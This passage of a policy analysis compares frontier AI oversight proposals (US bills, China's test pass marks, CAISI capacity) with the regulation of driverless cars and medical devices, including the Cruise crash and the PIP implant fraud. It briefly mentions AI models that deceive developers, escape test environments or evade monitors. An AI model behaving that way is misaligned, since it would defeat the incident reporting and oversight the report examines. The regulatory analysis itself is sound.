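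The incident mandate also shows that how quickly a regulator responds depends on when it finds out about a problem. The government acted one day after learning of this one, but the first visa application had been made in May, five months earlier.

### What Congress might do instead

Several bills would write some safety rules into law. They differ on who would test the models and whether anyone could stop a release.

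The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would give government the largest role. Developers above a set level of computing power would have to submit their models to a Department of Energy testing program before putting them on the market (Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). Of the bills, this one is the closest to how regulators approve new drugs.

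The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July with four cosponsors from both parties, relies more on outside checks. Developers would have to produce risk-management frameworks and model cards (summaries of a model's abilities and limits), report incidents and undergo independent audits, with requirements that vary by developer size, according to a press release on Capitol Releases. The Commerce Department would accredit the auditors, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). The sponsors' summary does not mention a power to block a model's release.

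A separate proposal from the same week, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let federal authorities halt a model. Congress could combine the two, with auditors handling routine checks and officials keeping an emergency power. That power would be much narrower than approving every launch, but it would still need a threshold for its use, or decisions would be as arbitrary as in the Fable 5 case.

Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act is the most modest proposal. It would require companies to notify the Commerce Department within seven days of discovering certain dangerous incidents (PYMNTS). The duty would apply only after an incident, but unlike the October mandate, it would have a deadline and be set in statute.

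Definitions will matter as much as institutions. The FRONTIER Act grew out of a much longer discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the draft's definition of a critical safety incident did not require actual harm, whereas most of the categories in the state laws do. But the draft left out the category for models that deceive their developers. It would probably have been better than the state laws at catching break-ins, but worse at catching models that hide their behaviour from their developers.

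The main argument against these federal bills is that they would replace state laws. The FRONTIER Act would create a single national standard for transparency, auditing and reporting on catastrophic risk. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the earlier draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but judged that as written it would do more harm than good because it would override so many state laws. Developers have an obvious reason to prefer one rule to fifty, but that preference isn't proof of regulatory capture, because fifty inconsistent rules could waste effort without making anyone safer. Much depends on whether Congress would let states set stricter rules than the federal standard.

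These bills have at least moved quickly so far, although introducing a bill is the easiest stage. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, noted that the FRONTIER Act went from discussion draft to introduced bill in seven weeks and called that fast for Congress on any subject.

### China's numerical tests

China has a more detailed government standard. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect in August 2023 and require a security assessment for public services that could influence opinion or mobilise people. About six months later, TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, published *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, which sets out how companies should carry out the assessment.

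The document sets pass marks. A company must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, test the model on at least 1,000 of them, and show that at least 90% of the answers are acceptable. It must also have at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them. Finally, it must have at least 500 harmless questions, of which the model may refuse no more than 5%. This last requirement is sensible, since a model could otherwise pass by refusing everything.

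Exact numbers make this standard easier to check, and two laboratories applying it would probably get more similar results than two applying an American company's framework. But the standard deals mostly with what a model may say, including political content, discrimination and breaches of privacy, and its pass marks would make little sense for the catastrophic risks that matter most. A service could give 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000 and still pass. That rate may be tolerable for rude or biased answers, but not for working instructions for a biological weapon.

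China also produced its standard quickly by international comparison, and companies have a strong incentive to follow it because they must pass the assessment. However, people who object to the political content of the tests cannot vote out the officials who set them, so government authorship does not make the standard accountable to the public in China.

### Whether governments have the staff

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that a rule against releasing untested models would be only as effective as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation's (CAISI's) capacity to test them. If CAISI had too few staff, officials would have to delay safe models or approve dangerous ones, and they would face commercial pressure to approve. But the institute also notes that there are only about five frontier labs, so government testing could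 be faster and more independent than building a market of private assessors from scratch.

CAISI does have experience. Anthropic and OpenAI have given it models to test before release since 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026 (Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026)). Its funding has been more limited. Congress allowed up to $10 million for CAISI's predecessor in 2024, enough to pay about a dozen researchers the $800,000 that Mueller and Yoo say some new AI PhDs can earn.

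Britain has tried to narrow the pay gap. In 2025 AISI advertised research posts at up to £145,000 a year, far above normal civil service pay but still well below what the companies offer. The European Commission said that year that its AI Office had more than 125 staff, but they also have to handle the rest of the AI Act and promote AI in Europe. Governments can apparently hire some good people for less than developers pay, perhaps because those people find the work interesting and important, but they cannot count on keeping them if a developer offers them a job.

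A government can also borrow resources from the companies it tests. When Anthropic got Fable 5 back, it promised to assign technical staff to work alongside government evaluators, provide significant computing power for their research, and contribute evaluations and tools. This would improve CAISI's tests, probably immediately. But the government would also be examining Anthropic's models partly with Anthropic's people and equipment, the sort of dependence Wei and colleagues wanted public expertise to prevent.

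Outside experts could watch for signs of that dependence if they could read the results. But in June the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). Without those reports, outsiders have little way to tell whether the government's testers are finding dangers that the companies missed.

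## What does the regulation of autonomous vehicles show?

Companies began running driverless cars on American roads before anyone had written a binding standard for how well the cars must drive. Manufacturers, standards committees, states and the federal government have all since tried to fill the gap. Although car crashes are much easier to learn from than AI catastrophes, the results give some idea of what each approach could achieve for frontier AI.

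### Who checks the driving

In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes federal standards for features such as brakes, mirrors, seat belts and airbags. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles and can sell them without NHTSA's approval. NHTSA can test vehicles afterwards, investigate defects and require recalls. European countries instead use type approval, in which an authority checks each new type of vehicle before it goes on sale.

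Self-certification seems to have worked well for ordinary cars. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026), NHTSA estimates that its standards saved 865,706 lives between 1968 and 2019. By law these standards must be practicable and objective, so a manufacturer and a government laboratory that run the same crash test should get the same result.

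But NHTSA wrote its standards for vehicles with human drivers, and states decide who may drive. Software that drives a car is both part of the vehicle and its driver. No federal standard tested how well it drove, so a driverless car with a steering wheel and pedals could meet every standard and still drive badly. By February 2026, 43 states had passed laws on automated vehicles, with different rules on permits and whether a human must sit in the car as a backup.

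NHTSA has been slow to write a standard for how automated vehicles drive. In December 2020, it sought comments on a safety framework for automated driving (NHTSA, 2020), and more than five years later it was still analysing the comments. By March 2026 it had completed only one of its 11 rulemakings on automated vehicles since 2018, a rule on protecting occupants in a crash. That month it announced that it would start work on performance requirements for driving software, according to its *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026).

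NHTSA has proposed exempting vehicles without manual controls from its requirements for gear displays and windscreen wipers. This is sensible, since these cars have no driver who needs to see out. But dropping a rule about wipers is far easier than specifying what counts as good driving.

### What the consensus standards require

Consensus bodies filled part of the gap. SAE International, an engineering association, first published J3016 in 2014 and has revised it three times. It sorts vehicles into levels of automation from 0 to 5. At Level 2, the car steers and brakes but a person must supervise it. At Level 3, it drives itself in limited conditions but may need the person to take over. A Level 4 car also drives itself in limited conditions but needs no human driver there, and a Level 5 car, which nobody has deployed, could drive anywhere. NHTSA and most of the industry use these terms.

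J3016 only defines terms, so a Level 4 car can be safe or dangerous. A system's level depends on what its manufacturer intends it to do, so that intent can determine which laws apply. Tesla told California officials that its "Full Self-Driving" software was Level 2, which kept it outside the state's rules for testing autonomous vehicles. Any frontier AI law that relies on developers to classify their own models could similarly let them influence which rules they face.

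Other standards deal with safety directly. ISO 26262, for example, covers failures such as a faulty chip in the braking system that stops a car from braking for a pedestrian. It requires a manufacturer to rate each hazard by how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises and whether the driver could avoid the harm. The worst hazards need the most rigorous engineering. ISO published the standard in 2011, after about six years of work.

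ISO 21448 covers cases where every part of the vehicle works but the software, for example, doesn't recognise a person lying in the road. It requires the manufacturer to search for situations that its system handles badly and to show that the remaining risk is acceptable. ISO issued a preliminary version in 2019 and the full standard in 2022.

UL 4600, which the American safety organisation UL published in 2020, covers vehicles that drive without human supervision. The standard requires the manufacturer to write a safety case for the whole vehicle and have someone independent assess it. The safety case must address a long list of hazards, but the standard doesn't set a minimum level of driving performance, so the company still decides how safe the vehicle needs to be.

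Careful manufacturers can use these standards to find their own mistakes. But no federal law requires manufacturers to follow any of them, so a careless company can ignore them until a customer, an insurer or a court objects.

### From voluntary reports to compulsory ones

In 2017 NHTSA invited companies to publish voluntary safety self-assessments describing how they protect the public. By March 2026, 33 companies had written one, and 24 of them were publicly available. The assessments resemble AI developers' safety frameworks, but companies commit to even less in them, since they can describe their safety measures without promising to stop if the measures fail.

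NHTSA took a firmer approach in June 2021, when it ordered companies to report crashes in which an automated system was in use within 30 seconds of the impact. Before then it had learned of such crashes haphazardly, for example from the news or the police. It could issue the order without a new standard or law because it already had the power to demand information from manufacturers.

Under the latest version of the order, NHTSA received reports of 517 alleged crashes involving automated driving systems and 787 involving Level 2 systems between June and December 2025. Its follow-up with companies contributed to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls by July 2026. NHTSA also publishes the crash reports, while California does not publish the incident reports it receives under SB 53.

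The order has been useful, then, but it depends on companies describing their crashes honestly.

### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman who had entered a San Francisco crossing against a red light, throwing her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The taxi braked hard but hit her too. Its software misclassified this as a collision with the side of the car and made the taxi pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at roughly 7 miles per hour. The taxi's hardware does not seem to have failed, which makes this the kind of danger ISO 21448 is meant to address.

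The fullest account is a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) filed with California's utilities commission. A Cruise engineer told colleagues at 3:45 a.m. that the car had moved again after the impact, and more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials that day. Cruise planned to play a 45-second video and let it "speak for itself". Its staff did not mention the dragging unless somebody asked.

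| Who Cruise briefed | What happened on 3 October |
|---|---|
| NHTSA | The connection faltered and an employee paused the video at the impact. Cruise sent the full video a few hours later. |
| California Department of Motor Vehicles | Cruise probably tried to play the full video, but connection problems may have hidden the dragging. |
| California Public Utilities Commission | An employee described the crash by phone without mentioning the dragging. Cruise sent the video on 19 October. |
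| San Francisco's transport, police and fire departments | They saw the full video clearly and asked about the dragging. |
| Journalists | They saw a clip that ended before the taxi hit the woman. |

Cruise also left the dragging out of its first written reports to NHTSA, although the agency's order required details of what happened before, during and after a crash. Cruise assigned a paralegal to draft the first report, who said he had not known about the dragging. In the update due ten days after the crash, the company reported nothing new. It disclosed the dragging in a written report to NHTSA on 3 November, after GM urged it to be more complete.

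By then California's Department of Motor Vehicles had suspended Cruise's permit for driverless cars. It did so on 24 October, 22 days after the crash, and complained that it had learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise then stopped driverless service in every city and recalled the driving systems of 950 vehicles to fix their software.

The fines came later and were fairly small. NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million civil penalty in September 2024 (Chapman, 2024, *NHTSA*). Cruise also added missing details to four other crash reports (NHTSA). California's utilities commission fined the company $112,500. In November 2024, Cruise agreed to pay $500,000 to resolve a criminal charge that it had given NHTSA a false record to influence its investigation. The deal was a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors do not pursue the charge as long as the company keeps to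 the terms (Claims Journal, 2024).

These penalties total about $2.1 million. Losing the permit surely hurt Cruise much more. The company cut 24% of its workforce in December 2023, and GM stopped funding its robotaxi business a year later. This suggests the power to withdraw permission can matter more than fines. NHTSA had no permit to suspend, because federal law did not require Cruise to get one.

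Quinn Emanuel found poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but said the evidence did not establish that Cruise meant to mislead them. Ten months later, Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). The law firm's clients were Cruise and GM, and it did not interview any regulators. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) noted that the firm's report quoted Cruise's internal discussions at length but none of GM's. The firm had access to every employee and 205,000 documents, so it did not lack information. AI developers invite similar doubts when they choose their own investigators and set the limits of the investigation, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face break-in.

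### Do driverless cars crash less?

NHTSA's crash counts alone aren't enough to answer this question, because companies don't have to report how many miles their cars drive. If driverless cars had driven twice as many miles, the same 517 crashes would mean half the crash rate.

Most published comparisons of autonomous vehicles with human drivers come from Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, or from its partners. In 2023 Waymo compared about 7 million driverless miles with human driving and found 85% fewer crashes with injuries. In 2025 its researchers extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles and reported 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. Waymo has an interest in these results, and its cars operate only in selected areas, so the results depend heavily on which human drivers the researchers choose for comparison. Outsiders can, however, check Waymo's crash numbers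 against NHTSA's published reports. The evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers do is fairly strong, but it doesn't show the same for other companies' cars.

Deaths are harder to compare than injuries because they are much rarer. About 39,345 people died on American roads in 2024, or roughly 1.2 for every 100 million miles driven. A driverless fleet with the same death rate would have about a 5% chance of driving 250 million miles without a death (e^(−1.2 × 2.5) ≈ 0.05). A company would therefore need to drive around that far without a death to be 95% confident that its cars were safer than the average driver. All the members of the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association together had driven 145 million miles by May 2025. Companies also keep changing their software, so miles driven with older versions may be weak evidence of how safe the current one is.

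### Rules for the driver

Britain set the required level of safety in law. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, ministers must consult groups representing industry, road users and road safety, then publish safety principles meant to ensure that self-driving vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". A vehicle needs government authorisation before it can legally drive itself, and a company takes responsibility for how it drives. The act makes it a crime for that company to withhold relevant safety information, which would cover much of what Cruise did.

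This approach defines how much risk is acceptable, which AI developers' frameworks mostly do not. But it has been slow. The Law Commissions began reviewing the subject in 2018, and the government planned to bring the act fully into force only in the second half of 2027.

The UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted global rules for automated driving on 24 June 2026, with the United States, China, Japan and Europe voting in favour. The rules require manufacturers to have a safety management system, write a safety case, validate their tests and monitor vehicles after release. The UN adopted one version for countries with type approval and another that also suits self-certification. Countries that voted for the second version must consider adopting it domestically but can decide not to.

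Owens (2025) argues that slow type-approval systems have held back driverless cars in many countries, while the more flexible American system made early testing easier. He still wants performance requirements, partly because they would help the public trust the cars.

The SELF DRIVE Act, introduced in the US House of Representatives in February 2026, would also require manufacturers to write a safety case. It would create a national database of crashes and miles driven, so that anyone could calculate crash rates (PolicySoup's *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026)). However, it would override state laws on autonomous vehicles, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026). A House panel advanced it by 12 votes to 11, after Debbie Dingell, one of the two members who drafted it, withdrew her support (Smart Cities Dive (2026)).

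A separate transport bill with rules for autonomous trucks and other commercial vehicles cleared its House committee by 62 votes to 2 in May. Holland & Knight (2026) wrote in June that it was unclear whether Congress would agree on the broader rules.

### What carries over to frontier AI

The evidence of capture is mixed. GM, Ford and Toyota formed a consortium with SAE in 2019 to develop safety principles that might shape later regulation (Insurance Journal (2019)). The carmakers' lobby group wants NHTSA to base any assessment of driverless cars on standards from bodies such as SAE and ISO (Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2025)). It also wants to keep self-certification (Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026)). If it gets both, manufacturers will help write the standard and then certify their own compliance. Self-certification can work for crash tests, which have clear results, but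 nobody has an equally clear test for driving.

In November 2026, NHTSA also proposed giving carmakers two more years, until September 2031, to meet its 2024 rule on automatic emergency braking. It said the technology had not progressed as much as expected. Safety campaigners objected that the same department was speeding up the deployment of driverless cars, which rely on automatic braking (Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*). NHTSA may be right about the technology, but the two positions are at least awkward to defend together.

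Governments acted fastest when they already had suitable powers. NHTSA could order crash reports years before it could write a driving standard, and California could suspend a permit within weeks. NHTSA has also made its conditions for exempting driverless vehicles from federal standards more flexible. It used to fix these conditions for the vehicle's whole life, which worked badly because the software kept changing. It now issues operating conditions that it can revise as the system improves or problems appear. A similar permit for a frontier model could begin with limited access and expand it as evidence accumulates, without new legislation each time.

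More technical knowledge would also help. Researchers still disagree about how to measure an automated car's safety, even though driving is a fairly well-defined task and human drivers provide a natural comparison. A model that can do thousands of tasks has no equally obvious comparison, so a standard for frontier AI can't simply require it to be as safe as a careful human.

Residents have also had limited influence over the cars on their streets. Catherine Chase, president of Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, told Congress that road users were "unknowing and unwitting participants" in testing (Chase). San Francisco took its complaints about robotaxis to Washington in July 2026, after traffic jams on the Fourth of July and malfunctions during a power outage (DiFeliciantonio (2026), in *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington*). In Washington itself, a bill to allow driverless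 cars stalled in November over jobs and safety (Collins (2026), in *Amid Questions About Workforce Development, Autonomous Vehicle Legislation Fails in Committee*). A national standard may be technically better than 50 state laws, but it leaves residents with fewer officials who have to listen to them.

Autonomous vehicles differ from frontier AI mainly in that they crash often enough for regulators to learn from experience. Suppose the public would accept at most a 1 in 1,000 chance per year that a given AI developer causes a catastrophe. By the same calculation as for road deaths, it would take about 3,000 developer-years without a catastrophe, or 600 years for five developers, to be 95% confident that the risk was that low. A clean record so far is therefore very weak evidence that the risk is acceptable, and a regulator that waited for the first catastrophe before ordering a recall would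 act too late. A recall may also be impossible if someone has stolen the model or its developer has published its weights.

Regulators could count smaller AI incidents, which are more common. NHTSA's order covers many crashes that hurt nobody, but California's AI law did not require a report on the Hugging Face break-in. Reports of models escaping test environments or evading their monitors could reveal faults early, as crash reports have done for cars. But nobody knows how well the number of small incidents predicts a catastrophe, and a model that hides its actions well would make the count too low.

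## What does the regulation of medical devices show?

The maker of a heart valve needs permission from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling it, whereas a carmaker can sell a new model without asking NHTSA. The FDA doesn't write most of the technical standards it relies on. Congress, the agency, standards committees and manufacturers each write part of the requirements for a device, and they have shared this work for decades.

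### Who writes what

Before 1976, American manufacturers could generally sell medical devices without review. The law Congress passed that year sorts devices into three classes by their risk and how well controls after sale can manage it, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011). Class I covers simple products such as bandages, most of which need no review. Makers of Class III devices, the riskiest, are supposed to go through premarket approval (PMA), in which they submit scientific evidence, usually including clinical trials, that the device is reasonably safe and effective.

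Most devices that the FDA reviews are in Class II and take the 510(k) route. The maker only has to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, called the "predicate". If there is no suitable predicate and the risk is moderate, the maker can file a De Novo request. If the FDA grants it, the device can then serve as a predicate for others. In fiscal year 2025 the agency received 4,151 510(k) submissions, 69 De Novo requests and 581 premarket approval (PMA) applications and supplements, according to the FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments FY2028-2032 (MDUFA VI)*.

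The FDA uses consensus standards when it reviews devices. It keeps a list of the standards it recognises, and a manufacturer can satisfy part of the review by submitting a "declaration of conformity" with one of them, as FDA's *Division of Standards and Conformity Assessment* explains. The manufacturer attests that the finished device meets all the standard's requirements and has passed all its tests, and can then usually submit less paperwork. This is a limited form of self-certification, because the agency still decides whether the device may go on sale and falsifying a declaration is illegal.

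Companies can usually choose another way to satisfy the reviewers, but some standards have become binding. Since February 2026, the FDA's rule on manufacturers' quality systems has incorporated the international standard ISO 13485, as *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* notes.

### One software device

Fibresolve is AI software that helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. It reached the American market through a De Novo request. Suppose a second company builds a rival product and wants to use Fibresolve as its predicate.

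The company would probably start with ISO 14971, the standard for managing the risks of medical devices. The company would list what could go wrong. The software might miss the disease, delaying a patient's treatment by months, or report it in somebody who doesn't have it. The company would then take each hazard through much the same steps as in ISO's general risk management standards. ISO 14971 sets no limit on missed diagnoses, so the company would set its own criteria for how much risk is acceptable.

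IEC 62304 covers how a manufacturer writes and maintains medical device software. It classifies software by the worst injury a failure could cause, and requires more documentation and testing where someone could die. The manufacturer must link each safety requirement to a test and track known faults. It could follow this process and document it well but still produce a badly designed algorithm.

The company then submits its declarations along with evidence of how accurately the software diagnoses patients. FDA reviewers compare the software with Fibresolve and can ask for more data or refuse clearance. Their review fills the kind of gap that Ziosi and colleagues identified in ISO's standards for AI risk, which set no limit on how likely a catastrophe may be. A committee can leave the limit unset if a competent public authority later judges the result. Frontier developers could likewise declare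 that they conform to a standard for running evaluations, but somebody outside the company would still have to decide whether the results were good enough.

### How a hip implant got through

Under the 510(k) route, a manufacturer has to show that its device is like an earlier one, called a predicate, which may never have been shown to be safe. Many predicates go back to devices already on sale in 1976.

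DePuy, a Johnson & Johnson subsidiary, sold a hip implant called the ASR XL, in which a metal ball moved inside a metal cup. The FDA cleared it through 510(k) without requiring a clinical trial. The metal surfaces could shed particles that damaged the surrounding tissue. DePuy recalled the implant worldwide in August 2010, after the joint registry of England and Wales showed that about one patient in eight needed another operation within five years. Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, writing in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2013, traced the implant's chain of predicates through 95 devices and more than five decades, including some early metal hips that had failed.

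DePuy also made a version for hip resurfacing, which used the same cup but needed premarket approval in the United States. The FDA asked for evidence of that version's safety and refused to approve it in 2009, but let the closely related product through when it asked about equivalence.

Metal-on-metal hips were Class III, but a transitional provision let them use 510(k) until the FDA required full applications in 2016, forty years after the law passed. The systematic review *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States* reports that the FDA cleared 228 of 342 Class III submissions through 510(k) between 2003 and 2007. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that such devices should either move to a lower class or go through PMA.

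Small differences can also add up. Suppose each new device could be 5% riskier than its predicate without a reviewer noticing. After 20 steps, the risk would be about 2.65 times the original (1.05^20). The EU's code of practice for AI has a comparable shortcut that lets a developer skip outside evaluation of a model that is similar to one already shown to be safe. Regulators could limit the drift by comparing each model with the last one that had a full evaluation, rather than with its immediate predecessor.

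### What the recall studies can show

Critics of 510(k) often cite recalls. Diana Zuckerman and her colleagues looked at the 113 recalls between 2005 and 2009 that the FDA considered most serious, and found that 80 of the devices (71%) had come through 510(k). Thirteen of those 80 were Class III. The researchers suggested that full review might have caught some problems earlier, but according to the systematic review, clinical trials are often too small to reveal a rare malfunction.

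A later study, *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021), appears to show the opposite. It covered 28,556 devices from 2008 to 2017. Of the devices recalled, 97% had been cleared through 510(k). But makers recalled devices with premarket approval at 2.7 times the rate of cleared devices, and for high-risk recalls the rate was 7.3 times as high.

Both results can hold because so few devices go through PMA. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 devices, 990 come through 510(k) and 10 through PMA. If makers recall 10% of the 510(k) devices and 30% of the PMA devices, they will recall 99 and 3 devices respectively. The 510(k) devices then account for 97% of recalls, although each is only a third as likely to be recalled as a PMA device.

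The higher rate for PMA devices doesn't show that stricter review makes devices less safe either. These devices are more dangerous to begin with, and doctors and manufacturers presumably watch them more closely. A fair test would compare similar devices that went through different routes. The two DePuy implants come close to that, but they are only one case.

Defenders of 510(k) can also point out that most cleared devices are never subject to a serious recall. *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices* (Dhawan, Boric and colleagues, 2026) followed 3,194 devices cleared between 2008 and 2023. Manufacturers recalled 197 of them (6.2%), and only 11 recalls (0.3% of all devices) were in the most serious category. For products whose failures affect one patient at a time, that risk may be acceptable in exchange for cheaper and quicker review. Frontier AI would need a much stricter standard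 if a single failure could kill thousands.

### The 2011 report and the replies

The FDA asked the Institute of Medicine, an independent health adviser to the government, whether the 510(k) process protected patients and promoted innovation. According to Medical Xpress' *FDA should invest in developing a new medical device clearance process* (2011), the institute's committee concluded that the process lacks the legal basis to be a reliable safety screen for moderate-risk devices and "cannot be transformed into one". It advised the FDA to stop spending resources on fixing 510(k) and to develop a replacement that combined clearance before sale with better monitoring afterwards. The committee did not claim that devices already on the market were generally unsafe.

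The consumer group Public Citizen welcomed the report. In *Public Citizen Applauds IOM's Findings and Recommendations*, the group's Carome summarised the report as finding that the 510(k) process was "broken and cannot be fixed". The FDA replied that it should improve 510(k) but not abolish it. AdvaMed, the device makers' trade association, argued that the committee wanted to replace a working programme with an untested structure it had not specified.

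AdvaMed's objection had some merit, since the committee left the design of the new system to others. But the same objection would apply to replacing almost any established system. Fifteen years later, 510(k) is still the main route, and thousands of companies have built their plans around it. Legislators who adopt a weak, temporary test for frontier AI could find it similarly hard to remove.

### Europe's private examiners

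In Europe, the manufacturer of a riskier medical device needs a certificate from a notified body, a private organisation designated by a government, before selling the device anywhere in the EU. Most devices need no approval from a public agency like the FDA. The manufacturer chooses the notified body and pays it, which gives the body a reason to keep manufacturers happy. Financial auditors and credit rating agencies have a similar conflict of interest.

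The best-known failure involved Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company that filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade gel described in its documents. Its notified body, the German company TÜV Rheinland, announced its regular factory visits, and PIP's staff hid the evidence beforehand. French government inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010. By then around 300,000 women had received the company's implants.

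Nobody has shown that TÜV Rheinland knew about the silicone, and it maintained that PIP had deceived it too. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that notified bodies such as TÜV Rheinland had no general duty to make surprise inspections or test devices, although they had to act on evidence of a problem. A French appeal court later found the company negligent anyway. A frontier AI auditor that reviews only the documents a developer hands over would be in much the same position.

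The EU responded with a stricter regulation in 2017. It required more clinical evidence, unannounced audits at least every five years, and a new assessment of every notified body that wanted to continue. These reforms dealt sensibly with what had gone wrong, but they also left fewer notified bodies with more work each. More than 50 had operated under the old rules, and only about 20 were ready when the new regulation took effect in May 2021.

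By October 2022, manufacturers had filed about 8,100 applications under the new rules and notified bodies had issued about 2,000 certificates. The EU feared that hospitals would run out of devices, so it postponed the deadline for moving older products to the new rules from May 2024 to the end of 2027 for the riskiest devices and the end of 2028 for others. Some devices can therefore stay on sale under the old certificates until 2028, 18 years after inspectors uncovered the PIP fraud.

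There are far fewer frontier AI products than medical devices to examine, but there are also very few qualified examiners. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, and the companies in the White House accord are due to hire their auditors by the end of this month. If legislators first let developers pick lenient auditors and then tighten the rules after a scandal, nobody may be able to do the stricter work in time. Legislators would do better to set demanding requirements early, while there are only a few developers to check.

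### Who pays the reviewers

The FDA employs its own reviewers, but device makers pay much of the cost through user fees, which Congress introduced in 2002. The Personalized Medicine Coalition, quoted by RAPS, put the fees' share of the review programme's costs at 11% in fiscal year 2003. According to the FDA's *FY 2025 MDUFA Financial Report*, the share was 48% in 2021 and 60% in 2025, when the agency spent $410 million from fees and $272 million from Congress.

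A company can't buy a favourable decision with its fee. The FDA pools the fees and may spend them on any permitted part of the review programme. It can collect them only if Congress keeps its own funding for the agency above a minimum.

Any influence is more likely to come through negotiation. The fee programme expires every five years, and before each renewal the FDA and the industry agree on what the agency will do with the money. The FDA also consults patients, doctors and academics, but it negotiates with the companies. The latest draft agreement, FDA's *MDUFA Performance Goals and Procedures, Fiscal Years 2028 Through 2032*, sets a goal of cutting the average time for a 510(k) decision from 128 days to 112 over five years. It also limits fee money for "real-world evidence", meaning data from ordinary medical care, to uses before a device goes on sale. If some of that money goes to NEST,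 an organisation that helps collect such data, trade associations get at least a quarter of the seats on its board.

The National Center for Health Research's *NCHR Public Comment on FDA Medical Device User Fee Amendments (MDUFA) VI* (2026) counts well over 200 requirements for the FDA in the draft, a few dozen for companies and a handful of vague mentions of safety or effectiveness. In *FDA Public Meeting on MDUFA VI*, Zuckerman, who runs the centre, compares the user fees to the entrance charge at a national park, arguing that visitors help pay for the rangers but don't get to tell them what to do.

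The industry defends the arrangement. In testimony for AdvaMed, Trunzo (2025) said that fees make reviews timely and predictable and that "the device industry and FDA are united in this mission". Patients benefit when a good device arrives sooner, and the draft states that nothing in it stops the agency from protecting public health. Even with fees in place, the FDA did not clear about a tenth of the 510(k) submissions for Class I and II devices between 2003 and 2007.

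There is little evidence here that fees make reviewers approve unsafe devices, but fairly good evidence of a milder kind of capture, in which the industry helps decide what the agency measures. The agency gets numerical targets for speed but hardly any for how often cleared devices later hurt people. Under the current agreement, it can collect more in fees if it meets certain targets. In 2025 it raised an extra $17 million because it had given companies written feedback on time two years earlier.

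Fees are still attractive for frontier AI because government testers are short of money. The FDA's device fees in 2025 were 41 times the $10 million that Congress allowed for CAISI's predecessor in 2024. But the FDA has about 30,000 registered establishments, so its budget depends little on any single manufacturer. If five frontier developers paid for their regulator, each would supply about a fifth of the fees and have considerable leverage whenever the fees came up for renewal. Congress could reduce that leverage by setting the fees permanently, without negotiated targets, and letting the regulator spend them on monitoring models after release.

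### Approving changes in advance

Regulators normally review a device on the assumption that it will stay the same. A change that could significantly affect safety usually requires a new submission, a rule that suits AI poorly. More than 1,500 devices with machine learning had FDA authorisation by June 2026, but makers generally lock the models before sale, according to *AEGIS*. A locked model can become less accurate as hospitals and patients change, and the FDA's database of injuries and malfunctions doesn't capture a gradual decline.

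In 2022 Congress gave the FDA express authority to approve changes to a device in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan for an AI device describe the changes and the methods for developing and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks. If an update follows the plan, the maker can release it without another submission to the FDA.

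Fibresolve's maker has used one. As *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes, the updated software had to meet the same targets as the original for detecting the disease and for ruling it out. No patient's data could appear in both training and testing, and the update could not perform worse than the original for particular groups of patients.

Like a developer's safety framework, a change control plan states in advance what the company will do and which results it will accept. But a device maker can't loosen its plan on its own. If it releases a significant change outside the plan, the device generally becomes illegal to sell, and the FDA can seek a seizure or an injunction. Under California's SB 53, by contrast, a developer can rewrite its framework and publish the new text up to 30 days later.

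The law also guards against the drift seen with hip implants. If another company's predicate is a device with a plan, the company must compare its product with the version the FDA reviewed. It can use a version changed later under the plan only if the FDA has cleared that version in a new submission.

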